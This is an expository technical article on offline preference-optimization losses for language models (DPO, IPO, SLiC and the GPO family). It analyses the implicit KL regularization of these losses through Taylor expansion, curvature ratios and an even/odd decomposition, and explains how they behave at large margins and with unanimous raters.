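# Taylor expansion of offline preference losses and the regularization implied by loss curvature

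## The KL penalty in RLHF and the losses trained on preference pairs

A language model trained only to predict text does not yet give the answers people want, so developers usually train it further on human judgments. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such judgments into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the model to produce responses that score highly. Later methods, known as offline preference optimization, skip the reward and train the model directly on the recorded pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO).

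RLHF and offline preference training both start from a model that already works reasonably well, and both need something to keep the new training from damaging it. RLHF uses an explicit KL penalty. The corresponding regularization in the offline methods is harder to identify, but one way to find it is to expand the loss in a Taylor series around the starting point. The linear term moves the model toward the preferences, and the quadratic term, set by the curvature of the loss, pulls it back toward the starting point.

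### The RLHF objective and its solution

The policy, π, is the model being trained. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, π_ref, which stays fixed and is usually a model already fine-tuned on good examples. Each model assigns a probability to every possible response y. These probabilities depend on the prompt, which the formulas below omit.

The reward comes from comparisons. Most RLHF work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a score r(y), and a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

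p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only reward differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent a cycle in which raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A. To fit the rewards, developers train a second network, the reward model, to minimize the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred ("winning") response of a pair and y_l the rejected one.

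The policy then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π||π_ref), with y sampled from π.

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from the current policy, and β sets its weight. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) followed earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 by subtracting β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each response. They expected that without the penalty, a policy trained for positive sentiment would end up producing incoherent text.

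The KL penalty serves at least two purposes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes it as a bonus for variety, which deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. This matters because the reward model is an approximation, and nobody has checked its scores on text unlike anything raters have judged.

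This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Some rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π||π_opt) for any policy π. The first part does not depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and reaches zero only at π = π_opt, so that policy is the unique maximum.

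The optimal policy is therefore the reference, reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β. If the reference produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

### From a loss on rewards to a loss on the policy

The formula is no recipe by itself, because Z runs over every response the model could write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that Z drops out as soon as one compares two responses. Taking logarithms of the solution, solving for the reward and subtracting gives

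log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [log(π_opt(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_opt(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))].

The reward model's loss depends on rewards only through the difference on the left. Replacing that difference with the right-hand side, and π_opt with the trainable policy π, gives a loss that can be minimized over π directly. This trains the language model without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

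The quantities on the right need names. The log-ratio of a response, w(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the change in its log-probability since training began. The margin of a pair is

ρ = w(y_w) − w(y_l),

and the scaled margin is v = βρ. The offline losses are functions f of this one number. Before the first training step π equals π_ref, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero.

Suppose the reference gives the preferred response probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.05, and that after training the policy gives them 0.03 and 0.04. (Whole responses have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the calculation uses only their ratios.) The log-ratios are log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and log 0.8 ≈ −0.223, so the margin between them is about 0.63. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is about 0.063. The margin is positive even though the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, because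 the margin measures change relative to the reference.

If both of the policy's probabilities then halve, to 0.015 and 0.02, both log-ratios fall by log 2 and the margin does not change, although the policy has moved a further 0.035 of probability onto responses outside the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this problem with both DPO and the related method IPO, whose losses control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but do not keep either probability close to its value under the reference.

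In DPO, the coefficient β is both the weight of the KL penalty in the objective and the multiplier of the margin in the loss. The two can be set separately, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, where most experiments used 0.05 for the multiplier and 0.5 for the β of the objective.

The data distribution μ is the distribution from which the responses in the preference pairs were drawn. In the theory, a rater compares two independent draws from μ, and the preferred one becomes y_w and the other y_l. Real datasets can mix several sources. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which later papers reuse, and the candidates came from the current policy, the initial policy, the original posters and various baseline systems. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs from π_ref, but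 note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is not available, they first fit π_ref to the preferred responses to bring it closer to that model. In general, μ matches neither the reference nor the policy.

### Six loss functions

DPO uses the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues), which appeared in the same month, May 2023, adapted the earlier technique of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) to human preferences. It uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly until the preferred response leads by a set amount and is flat after that. In October 2023, Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss meant to keep the model near its reference even when raters always agree. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues,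 2024) placed all three methods in one family, GPO, in which the training loss is the average of f(βρ) over pairs from μ and the methods differ only in f.

Tang and colleagues start by treating reward learning from comparisons as a classification problem. The classifier is right about a pair when the reward difference is positive. Counting its errors gives a step function, which is useless for gradient descent, so statisticians have long replaced it with smoother curves. Any of these curves becomes an offline preference loss once the scaled margin replaces the reward difference. Tang and colleagues require that the curve, f, slope downwards at zero, so that training begins by raising the margin. They list six such curves, three of which had no counterpart among existing offline methods.

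| Loss | f(v), with v = βρ | Offline method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−v)) | DPO |
| Squared | (v − 1)² | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | SLiC |
| Exponential | exp(−v) | none before GPO |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − v))² | none before GPO |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(v))² | none before GPO |

The hinge row in the table differs slightly from the method Zhao and colleagues published. Their loss compares the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference model. A separate term rewards the policy for giving high probability to a target text, either a human-written example or the best of the model's own samples. That term replaced the KL penalty and removed the need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. Liu and colleagues added the reference model to the hinge loss and dropped the extra term after finding that it brought no significant improvement. The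 version in the table is essentially theirs under a different name, so any regularization must come through the margin.

IPO needs a conversion, because its authors wrote it with a different coefficient. Their reward is the win rate: r(y) is the probability that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from μ. They maximize its average minus τ KL(π||π_ref), and arrive at the sampled loss (ρ − 1/(2τ))², up to a constant factor. The 2 appears because each recorded pair enters their loss in both orders. The target is 1/τ in the order the rater chose and 0 in the reverse, and the two squares combine into one whose target lies halfway. The GPO form (βρ − 1)² has its minimum at ρ = 1/β. Setting the two targets equal gives

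β = 2τ.

For example, when τ = 0.1, β is 0.2 and both forms pull the margin towards 5. In the GPO notation, IPO therefore maximizes twice the win rate minus β times the KL divergence. Published formulas use different conventions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss with a target of ½ instead of 1, so its coefficient is τ. Using a value of β from one paper in another paper's formula without checking the convention can change the intended margin by a factor of two.

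The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues include it in GPO, which they define as a family of convex functions, meaning curves that never bend downwards. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos explicitly gave up convexity when they introduced the loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), so that a few badly mislabelled examples could not dominate the training of a classifier. Their loss levels off at 1 for very negative v, where the exponential and squared losses grow without limit. (They wrote exp(2v) where the GPO table has exp(v), which only rescales v.) The second derivative of the table's version shows that it bends upwards for v above −log 2, about −0.69, and downwards below that. It therefore bends upwards at v = 0, where training starts. Arguments that need only the shape of f near zero still apply to it, but those that rely on convexity everywhere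 do not.

### Regularization without samples

During training, an RLHF algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them and computes the log-ratio of each. If the policy becomes more likely to produce an unusual kind of answer, such answers appear among the samples and the penalty grows. The samples also provide a running estimate of the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues needed this estimate because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments, they adjusted β during training to steer the divergence to a chosen value.

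Offline training has no such estimate unless someone adds it. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that these methods train only on responses already in the dataset and draw no fresh samples from the policy. None of the six formulas contains a KL term, and the reference policy enters only through the margins of the recorded pairs.

The KL constraint in DPO is usually described as implicit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as built into the loss through the reference model, and the derivation does begin from the KL-penalized objective. But the step that removed Z used a property of the optimal policy, and a model partway through training is not that policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, accordingly hold that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution,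 not during training. Training runs stop long before an exact optimum and use finite data that another model may have generated. Since the loss never samples from the policy, this leaves open what keeps the policy near its reference.

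## Expanding the loss around zero margin

Training starts with every margin at zero. While the margins are still small, a smooth loss f lies close to the parabola with the same value, slope and curvature at zero. That parabola is the second-order Taylor expansion:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f'(0)βρ + ½ f''(0)β²ρ².

Tang and colleagues average it over the preference pairs to find where the regularization in offline training comes from:

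E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)β E[ρ] + f''(0)β² E[½ρ²].

The constant f(0) is the loss before training, which is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for DPO. Its gradient is zero, so it doesn't affect what the model learns.

Minimizing the linear term trains the policy to follow the preferences, because f'(0) is negative for every GPO loss and the term therefore falls as the average margin rises. On its own, the term has no minimum and does not tie the policy to the reference. Since π_ref is fixed, it contributes only a constant to the linear term, so training on that term alone from a given starting point would produce the same updates whatever the reference was.

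The reference policy begins to matter in the quadratic term. This term contains the quadratic penalty E[½ρ²], half the average squared margin over the data pairs, which Tang and colleagues call the μ-weighted squared loss. If f''(0) is positive, the penalty raises the loss whenever any margin is nonzero. The penalty is zero only when the policy's probability for every response in the data is the same multiple of the reference policy's probability. That multiple must be 1 if the data include every response the policy can produce.

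In the earlier example, where β = 0.1 and the scaled margin was 0.063, DPO's linear term is −0.0314 and its quadratic term is +0.0005. Adding the constant gives 0.6622, which matches the exact loss to four decimal places. The linear term, which reflects the preferences, dominates at this stage, and the pull back towards the reference grows in proportion to the margin.

The expansion also shows how β can set the strength of the regularization when β multiplies the whole margin. The linear term is proportional to β and the quadratic term to β², so increasing β strengthens the quadratic term relative to the linear one.

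The gradient of DPO shows the same split. Rafailov and colleagues derive that each pair's update raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with weight βσ(−βρ). At zero margin this is β/2 for every pair. For small margins it is roughly

β/2 − β²ρ/4,

where the constant part comes from the linear term of the loss and the declining part from the quadratic term.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline without this weighting. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one at constant rates, which is close to following the linear term alone. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts mostly repeated the word "when". Rafailov and colleagues attribute the collapse to unconstrained minimization of the rejected responses' likelihood, and they left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. Because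 the baseline lacks all of DPO's weighting, including the higher-order part, its failure can't be attributed specifically to the missing quadratic term, but it does suggest that the linear term is not a usable objective by itself.

A Taylor expansion can start from any point, but its quadratic term measures departure from the reference only when that point is zero margin. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) expands the logistic loss around the expected margin to relate the average loss to the variance of a margin estimate, so the quadratic term there measures spread around the expected margin.

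### Which terms depend on the raters

A recorded pair shows which response won, but not how many raters would have agreed. To bring disagreement in, let y₁ and y₂ be the two responses before anyone has compared them, let p be the probability that y₁ wins, and write d = w(y₁) − w(y₂) for the difference of their log-ratios. The margin is d if y₁ wins and −d if y₂ wins. The expected loss for the pair is therefore

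p f(βd) + (1 − p) f(−βd) ≈ f(0) + (2p − 1) f'(0)βd + ½ f''(0)β²d².

The linear terms for the two outcomes have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving the factor 2p − 1. The quadratic terms are equal because squaring removes the sign, and their weights p and 1 − p sum to one.

The linear term has its full strength when all raters prefer y₁, half that strength at 75% agreement, and none when raters split evenly. Swapping every label in the dataset would reverse its sign. The quadratic term doesn't depend on the labels and can be computed from the responses and the two models alone. It is called a regularizer because it penalizes change regardless of which response raters prefer.

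Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the best value for a pair considered alone:

d = (2p − 1)/(κβ), where κ = f''(0)/|f'(0)|.

The curvature ratio κ is the strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear one. The larger κβ is, the less the policy moves for a given level of rater agreement. For DPO, κ is ½, so at β = 0.1 the quadratic approximation has its minimum at d = 4 for a pair with 60% agreement. The exact logistic loss has its minimum at log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is about 4.05. The two minima are this close only for pairs on which raters are fairly evenly divided.

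The formula also gives d the right sign, positive when most raters prefer y₁. Tang and colleagues connect this with Bayes consistency, a result from classification theory. For any convex, continuously differentiable f with f'(0) < 0, the minimizer of the full loss, not just of its expansion, also has the right sign.

Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, and a single recorded pair looks the same whether 60% or 100% of raters would have agreed. The factor 2p − 1 then emerges only on average, over many pairs that the model treats alike. Averaging over opponents drawn from μ turns the linear term into a sum over single responses:

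E[ρ] = 4 E[(r(y) − ½) w(y)], with y sampled from μ,

where r(y) is the win rate. The linear term thus pushes up the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and pushes down the rest, in proportion to their distance from one half.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) proved that this separation is exact for DPO at any margin. The logistic loss equals −v/2 plus a function that has the same value at v and −v, so the labels affect the loss only through −v/2.

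### The local match with IPO

A parabola with a downward slope and upward curvature at zero has its lowest point at a positive margin. Completing the square makes this point visible:

f(0) + f'(0)βρ + ½ f''(0)β²ρ² = A (κβρ − 1)² + f(0) − A, where A = f'(0)²/(2f''(0)).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it. The ρ² coefficient is Aκ²β² = ½ f''(0)β², and the ρ coefficient is −2Aκβ = −|f'(0)|β, which equals f'(0)β because f'(0) is negative. Averaging over pairs gives

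E[f(βρ)] ≈ A E[(κβρ − 1)²] + constant.

The expression inside the average is the IPO loss with κβ in place of β. The factor A only rescales the loss, and the constant has no gradient. Any smooth loss with f'(0) < 0 and f''(0) > 0 therefore behaves like IPO near zero margin, with coefficient κβ and a target margin of 1/(κβ).

Tang and colleagues reach the same correct result in an appendix, but an intermediate line mistakenly puts the square outside the average, as (κβE[ρ] − 1)². This differs from the correct expression by κ²β² times the variance of the margin, which can be large. Suppose κβ = 0.05, so that the target margin is 20, and a policy has a margin of 0 on half of the pairs and 40 on the other half. Its average margin is 20, so the misplaced square gives a loss of zero. The correct expression gives 1, the same as for an untrained policy.

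For DPO, A is ½ and the approximation reads

log(1 + exp(−v)) ≈ ½ (v/2 − 1)² + 0.193.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which gives κβ = 0.05. DPO then starts out like the squared loss at β = 0.05, with a target margin of 20. For Reddit summarization they used β = 0.5, which lowers the target to 4. In the original IPO notation, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also uses, a target of 20 means τ = 0.025.

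The two losses match in the direction of their updates and in how fast those updates weaken. At a margin of 4, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is −0.0401, down about 20% from −0.05 at zero margin. The derivative of the squared loss at 0.05 goes from −0.1 to −0.08, also a 20% fall. The squared loss gives updates twice as large throughout this range, but changing the learning rate can compensate for that.

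A margin of 20 means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. Small changes per token can add up to this, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If both responses have 100 tokens, the margin reaches 20 if the average log-probability per token rises by 0.1 in the preferred response and falls by 0.1 in the rejected one.

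Since margins measure change from the reference, a policy can hit the target exactly and still rank the rejected response higher. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the optimal IPO policy ranks every pair correctly only if the target is large enough to overcome the reference's bias towards the rejected response. A smaller κβ corrects more of these pairs but moves the policy further from the reference.

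For DPO the target of 20 describes only the parabola. The logistic loss itself has no minimum and is still falling at that margin.

### The curvature ratio of the six losses

Differentiating each of the GPO losses at zero gives these values:

| Loss | f'(0) | f''(0) | κ | Target margin 1/(κβ) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
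| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

At the same β, the exponential, squared and truncated quadratic losses regularize twice as strongly near zero margin as the logistic and Savage losses. DPO therefore needs twice IPO's β to start with the same balance between preference optimization and regularization. Language-model experiments only partly support this ranking.

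Multiplying a loss by a positive constant scales its slope and curvature equally and leaves its minimizer unchanged, so the second derivative alone would give a different and misleading ranking. By f''(0), the squared loss looks eight times as strongly regularized as the logistic loss, and the Savage loss half as strongly. In one plot, Tang and colleagues divide the logistic loss by log 2 so that its curve passes through 1 at zero margin. This raises its curvature there from 0.25 to about 0.36 and steepens its slope from −0.5 to about −0.72, but the ratio of curvature to slope magnitude stays at ½ and the preferred policy is the same.

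Changing the loss in this way alters the size of each gradient step, much as a different learning rate would. This effect is small with optimizers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, because these optimizers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

κ is also the rate at which the loss slope f'(v) shrinks in magnitude as the scaled margin v increases from zero. For small v, f'(v) ≈ f'(0)(1 − κv), so each increase of 0.1 in v reduces the slope's magnitude by about 5% of its value at zero under the logistic loss and about 10% under the exponential loss.

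Rescaling the horizontal axis, however, changes κ. Replacing f(v) with f(cv) multiplies the slope at zero by c and the curvature by c², which multiplies κ by c. The original Savage loss, written with exp(2v), has κ = 1 instead of ½. IPO written with a target of ½ has κ = 2 but half the coefficient β, so κβ is unchanged. Because κ depends on how the loss is written, comparisons between methods should use the product κβ, which is the same under any of these conventions.

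The match with IPO does not extend to SLiC's hinge loss because the hinge has no curvature at zero. It is smooth there and has its kink at v = 1, so its Taylor expansion around zero exists and is exact up to the kink, but contains only the linear term. Tang and colleagues say, less precisely, that the expansion does not work for SLiC because its loss is not smooth.

The consequences appear on pairs where raters disagree. For scaled log-ratio differences v = βd between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is linear, 1 − (2p − 1)v. With 51% agreement, it slopes down slightly all the way to v = 1, which at β = 0.1 is a difference of d = 10. Unanimous raters would give the same optimum. Under the squared loss with the same β, 51% agreement gives an optimum of only d = 0.2, because the curvature offsets the weak preference at a small difference. Any regularization in the hinge loss comes from the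 kink, where the gradient for a labeled pair drops to zero.

The truncated quadratic loss also changes form at v = 1, but below that point it is identical to the squared loss, so its expansion is exact until a pair reaches its target.

### Margin losses and probability estimates

Tang and colleagues remark that the ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)| is related to earlier work by Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015), *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates*, which studied how the choice of loss affects a classifier trained on limited data. The relation is inverse, which is easy to miss because both works discuss regularization strength.

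Their classifier gives each example a score v, whose sign determines the predicted class. If an example belongs to the positive class with probability p, some score minimizes the expected loss, and for many losses that score determines p. When v is the minimizing score, p = σ(v) for the logistic loss and p = σ(2v) for the exponential loss. Training on a finite set leaves an error in the score. To first order, the resulting error in the probability is the score error times the slope of the curve from scores to probabilities.

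Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos define the regularization strength of a loss as one divided by the slope of the estimated probability as a function of the score. At a score of zero, this slope is ¼ for the logistic loss and ½ for the exponential loss, so the strengths are 4 and 2. An error of 0.1 in the score there shifts the estimated probability by about 0.025 under the logistic loss and 0.05 under the exponential loss.

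They then connect this strength to the shape of the loss. Many losses approach zero without reaching it, so there is no obvious point at which an example counts as safely classified. They therefore expand the loss to second order around zero margin and define the loss margin as the point where the resulting parabola reaches its minimum, −f'(0)/f''(0). The loss margin is 1/κ in the notation used here, which equals 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. They prove that the regularization strength at zero is twice the loss margin, or 2/κ. If the curve from scores to probabilities is steepest at zero, as it is for both of these losses, the strength never falls below 2/κ.

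So a high κ means strong regularization for Tang and colleagues and weak regularization for Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. In DPO, σ(βρ) is the model's implied probability that the preferred response wins. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos describe the benefit of a low κ, which makes such probabilities less sensitive to errors in the scaled margin. But it does so by placing a given probability at a larger margin, and in preference training a larger margin is a larger departure from the reference. For a pair with 73% agreement, the optimal scaled margin is 1 under the logistic loss and 0.5 under the exponential loss, so the exponential loss keeps the policy closer to the reference but gives a less steady probability estimate.

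The same paper explains why the logistic and Savage losses have the same κ in the table, although their curves look quite different. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos split a loss into a link, which assigns an optimal score to each probability, and a binding function, which governs the behaviour far from zero, including the sensitivity to mislabelled examples. The strength at zero depends only on the link, and the two losses have the same link, with an optimal score of log(p/(1 − p)). Their binding functions differ, which is why the Savage loss tolerates badly mislabelled examples better.

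The hinge loss does not fit this scheme because its optimal score is 1 for every p above one half, so the probability cannot be recovered from the score. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) later gave a similar characterization of losses that does not require probabilities to be recoverable from scores.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also tested whether tuning the strength helps. They added an adjustable gain to several losses and used them in boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. For the logistic loss, a gain of g replaces v with v/g, apart from a constant factor, so g corresponds to 1/β. One task was to distinguish letters in the first half of the alphabet from those in the second. The best gain was 0.5 with 4,000 training examples, 1.66 with 2,000 and 2 with 1,000, so less data called for more regularization, in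 their sense of the word. On 16,000 test examples, the tuned loss made 109 fewer errors than the exponential loss with the full training set and 260 fewer with the smallest one.

This is good evidence about boosting, but it does not support lowering β when preference data are scarce. A higher gain corresponds to a lower β, which moves the implied preference probabilities closer to 1/2 at any given margin but also weakens the quadratic term that keeps the policy near its reference.

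## How the losses behave at large margins

The Taylor expansion describes a loss well only while scaled margins are small. For DPO, the quadratic approximation log 2 − v/2 + v²/8 compares with the exact logistic loss as follows:

| v | Exact loss | Quadratic | Exact slope | Slope of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.318 | −0.269 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.193 | −0.119 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.693 | −0.018 | +0.500 |

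Training raises the margin where the slope of the loss is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. At v = 1, the slopes of the logistic loss and the parabola differ by about 7%. At v = 2, the parabola reaches its minimum and would keep the margin there, while the logistic loss still raises it at about a quarter of the rate at v = 0. At v = 4, the parabola would lower the margin as fast as it raised it at v = 0, while the logistic loss still raises it slightly.

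### The remainder and the limit of convergence

The logistic expansion has no cubic term, so the first omitted term is −v⁴/192. The fourth derivative of the loss is largest in magnitude at v = 0, where it equals −1/8. The quadratic approximation is therefore never below the exact loss at any margin, and exceeds it by at most v⁴/192. At v = 0.5, which is a margin of 5 when β = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.0003.

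The series converges only for |v| below π, so adding more terms does not reliably improve the estimate at larger margins. At v = 2, the fourth-order term changes the estimate from 0.193 to 0.110, closer to the true 0.127. At v = 4, the same term gives −0.640, which is impossible for a loss that is always positive, and the sixth-order term, v⁶/2880, raises the estimate to 0.782. The limit is π because 1 + exp(−v) equals zero at the complex values v = ±iπ, where its logarithm is infinite, and a power series cannot converge farther from its center than the nearest such point.

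In terms of the margin itself, the limit is ρ ≈ 31 at β = 0.1 and ρ ≈ 6.3 at β = 0.5. Long responses can reach these margins through small changes per token.

Convergence does not guarantee that the first few terms are accurate. The series for the exponential loss converges for every v, but at v = 2 its quadratic approximation is 1, while the true loss is 0.135. The quadratic approximation is exact everywhere only for IPO.

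### The exact split into even and odd parts

The useful feature of the expansion, a preference term plus a term that ignores the labels, does not depend on small margins. Any function f is the sum of an even part, which has the same value at v and −v, and an odd part, which changes sign:

e(v) = ½[f(v) + f(−v)], o(v) = ½[f(v) − f(−v)].

Swapping the label of a pair replaces v with −v, which leaves e unchanged and reverses o. If y₁ wins with probability p, and d is again the difference between the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂, the expected loss is exactly

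e(βd) + (2p − 1) o(βd).

The Taylor formula keeps only the first terms of each part. The full parts, for v ≥ 0, are:

| Loss | Even part | Odd part |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(2cosh(v/2)) | −v/2 |
| Squared (IPO) | v² + 1 | −2v |
| Exponential | cosh(v) | −sinh(v) |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 up to v = 1, then (1 + v)/2 | −v up to v = 1, then −(1 + v)/2 |
| Truncated quadratic | v² + 1 up to v = 1, then (1 + v)²/2 | −2v up to v = 1, then −(1 + v)²/2 |
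| Savage | ½ − 1/(4cosh²(v/2)) | −½tanh(v/2) |

cosh(v) is the average of exp(v) and exp(−v), sinh(v) is half their difference, and tanh(v) is sinh(v) divided by cosh(v). The logistic row follows from factoring exp(−v/2) out of 1 + exp(−v).

The odd part of the DPO and IPO losses is linear. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) introduced the name "linear-odd" for such losses in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*. Their definition requires neither smoothness nor convexity. Examples include the logistic loss, with odd part −v/2, and the squared loss, with odd part −2v. They note that the standard hinge loss does not qualify, and acknowledge that the rewriting of the logistic loss is older than their paper. The separation that Guo, Li and Chen proved for DPO is the same identity applied to preference pairs.

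In a study of classifiers trained on incomplete or noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, a linear-odd loss depends on the labels only through one vector, the average over examples of the features multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). A similar result holds for preference data because a language model's margins are differences of log-ratios, even though the model is not a linear classifier. The labels affect the DPO and IPO losses only through the average margin, in which each response's log-ratio has a weight proportional to the number of comparisons it wins minus the number it loses.

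Suppose a dataset records that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Each response has one win and one loss, so the preference term vanishes and the reference policy is optimal at every β. More generally, suppose the policy can set every log-ratio freely, μ gives weight to every response and a finite optimum exists. At that optimum, the average pull of the even part on each response balances a push proportional to the response's win rate minus one half. The pull grows with the response's log-ratio, so DPO and IPO both rank the log-ratios by win rate but space them differently.

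The spacing depends on the even part of the loss, which is the regularizer. DPO's regularizer is close to log 2 + v²/8 near v = 0 and close to v/2 for large v. At v = 10 it is 4.3 above its value at v = 0, whereas the quadratic term alone would add 12.5. Its slope, ½tanh(v/2), is 0.23 at v = 1 and 0.48 at v = 4, and approaches ½ as v grows. IPO's regularizer has slope 2v, which grows without limit.

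Patrini and colleagues also showed that subtracting a linear term from any even function gives such a loss. In preference training, this would let practitioners choose the regularizer separately from the preference term. For a pair on which raters always agree, a finite optimum exists only if the even function's slope matches that of the linear term at some finite margin.

### Optimal margins when raters nearly agree

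For DPO, the slopes of the even and odd parts balance when ½tanh(v/2) = (2p − 1)/2, which gives v = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. The quadratic approximation gives v = 4p − 2 instead.

| Agreement p | Exact optimal v | Optimal v from the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |

According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, perfect optimization multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and 90% agreement, that factor is about 3.5 billion, while the quadratic approximation gives about 8.9 million.

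The slopes explain the infinite value in the last row. With unanimous raters, the odd part pushes the margin up with constant strength ½. The even part pulls it down with strength ½tanh(v/2), which is always less than ½, so the net push is upward at every finite margin. In IPO, the push has strength 2 and the pull has strength 2v, so they balance at v = 1.

A policy can't always give every pair the margin that would be optimal for that pair alone. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the log-odds result for a predictor that can treat every pair independently, then studies the restriction that DPO adds. Because DPO's margins are differences of log-ratios, the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they follow the Bradley–Terry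 model.

The optimal values of v can conflict even when the ranking is consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 90% agreement, every pair has an optimal v of 2.20, but adding the margins for A over B and B over C gives 4.39 for A over C. With equal weight on the three pairs, the logistic loss is lowest at about 1.63 for each of the neighbouring pairs and 3.27 for A against C. This error comes from the form of the margin, so a larger network doesn't remove it.

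### Deterministic preferences

Azar and colleagues argued that the KL regularization in DPO can vanish when preferences are unanimous. If raters always prefer y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero for any value of β. As preferences become more deterministic, the same β restrains the policy less.

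When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO maximize average log-odds of preference minus a KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to about 91%. The KL penalty, however, can be bounded. If the reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses, even a policy that always produces the same one has a KL divergence from it of only log 2, so a large enough reward difference outweighs the penalty at any fixed β.

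Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably for language models because raters rarely agree completely. The argument can still apply, though, because the loss is computed from recorded labels, not the underlying rate of agreement. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that a few judgments record as 100%. In that case, three independent raters would all side with the majority 51% of the time. With one rater, as in most datasets, the recorded preference is always 100%.

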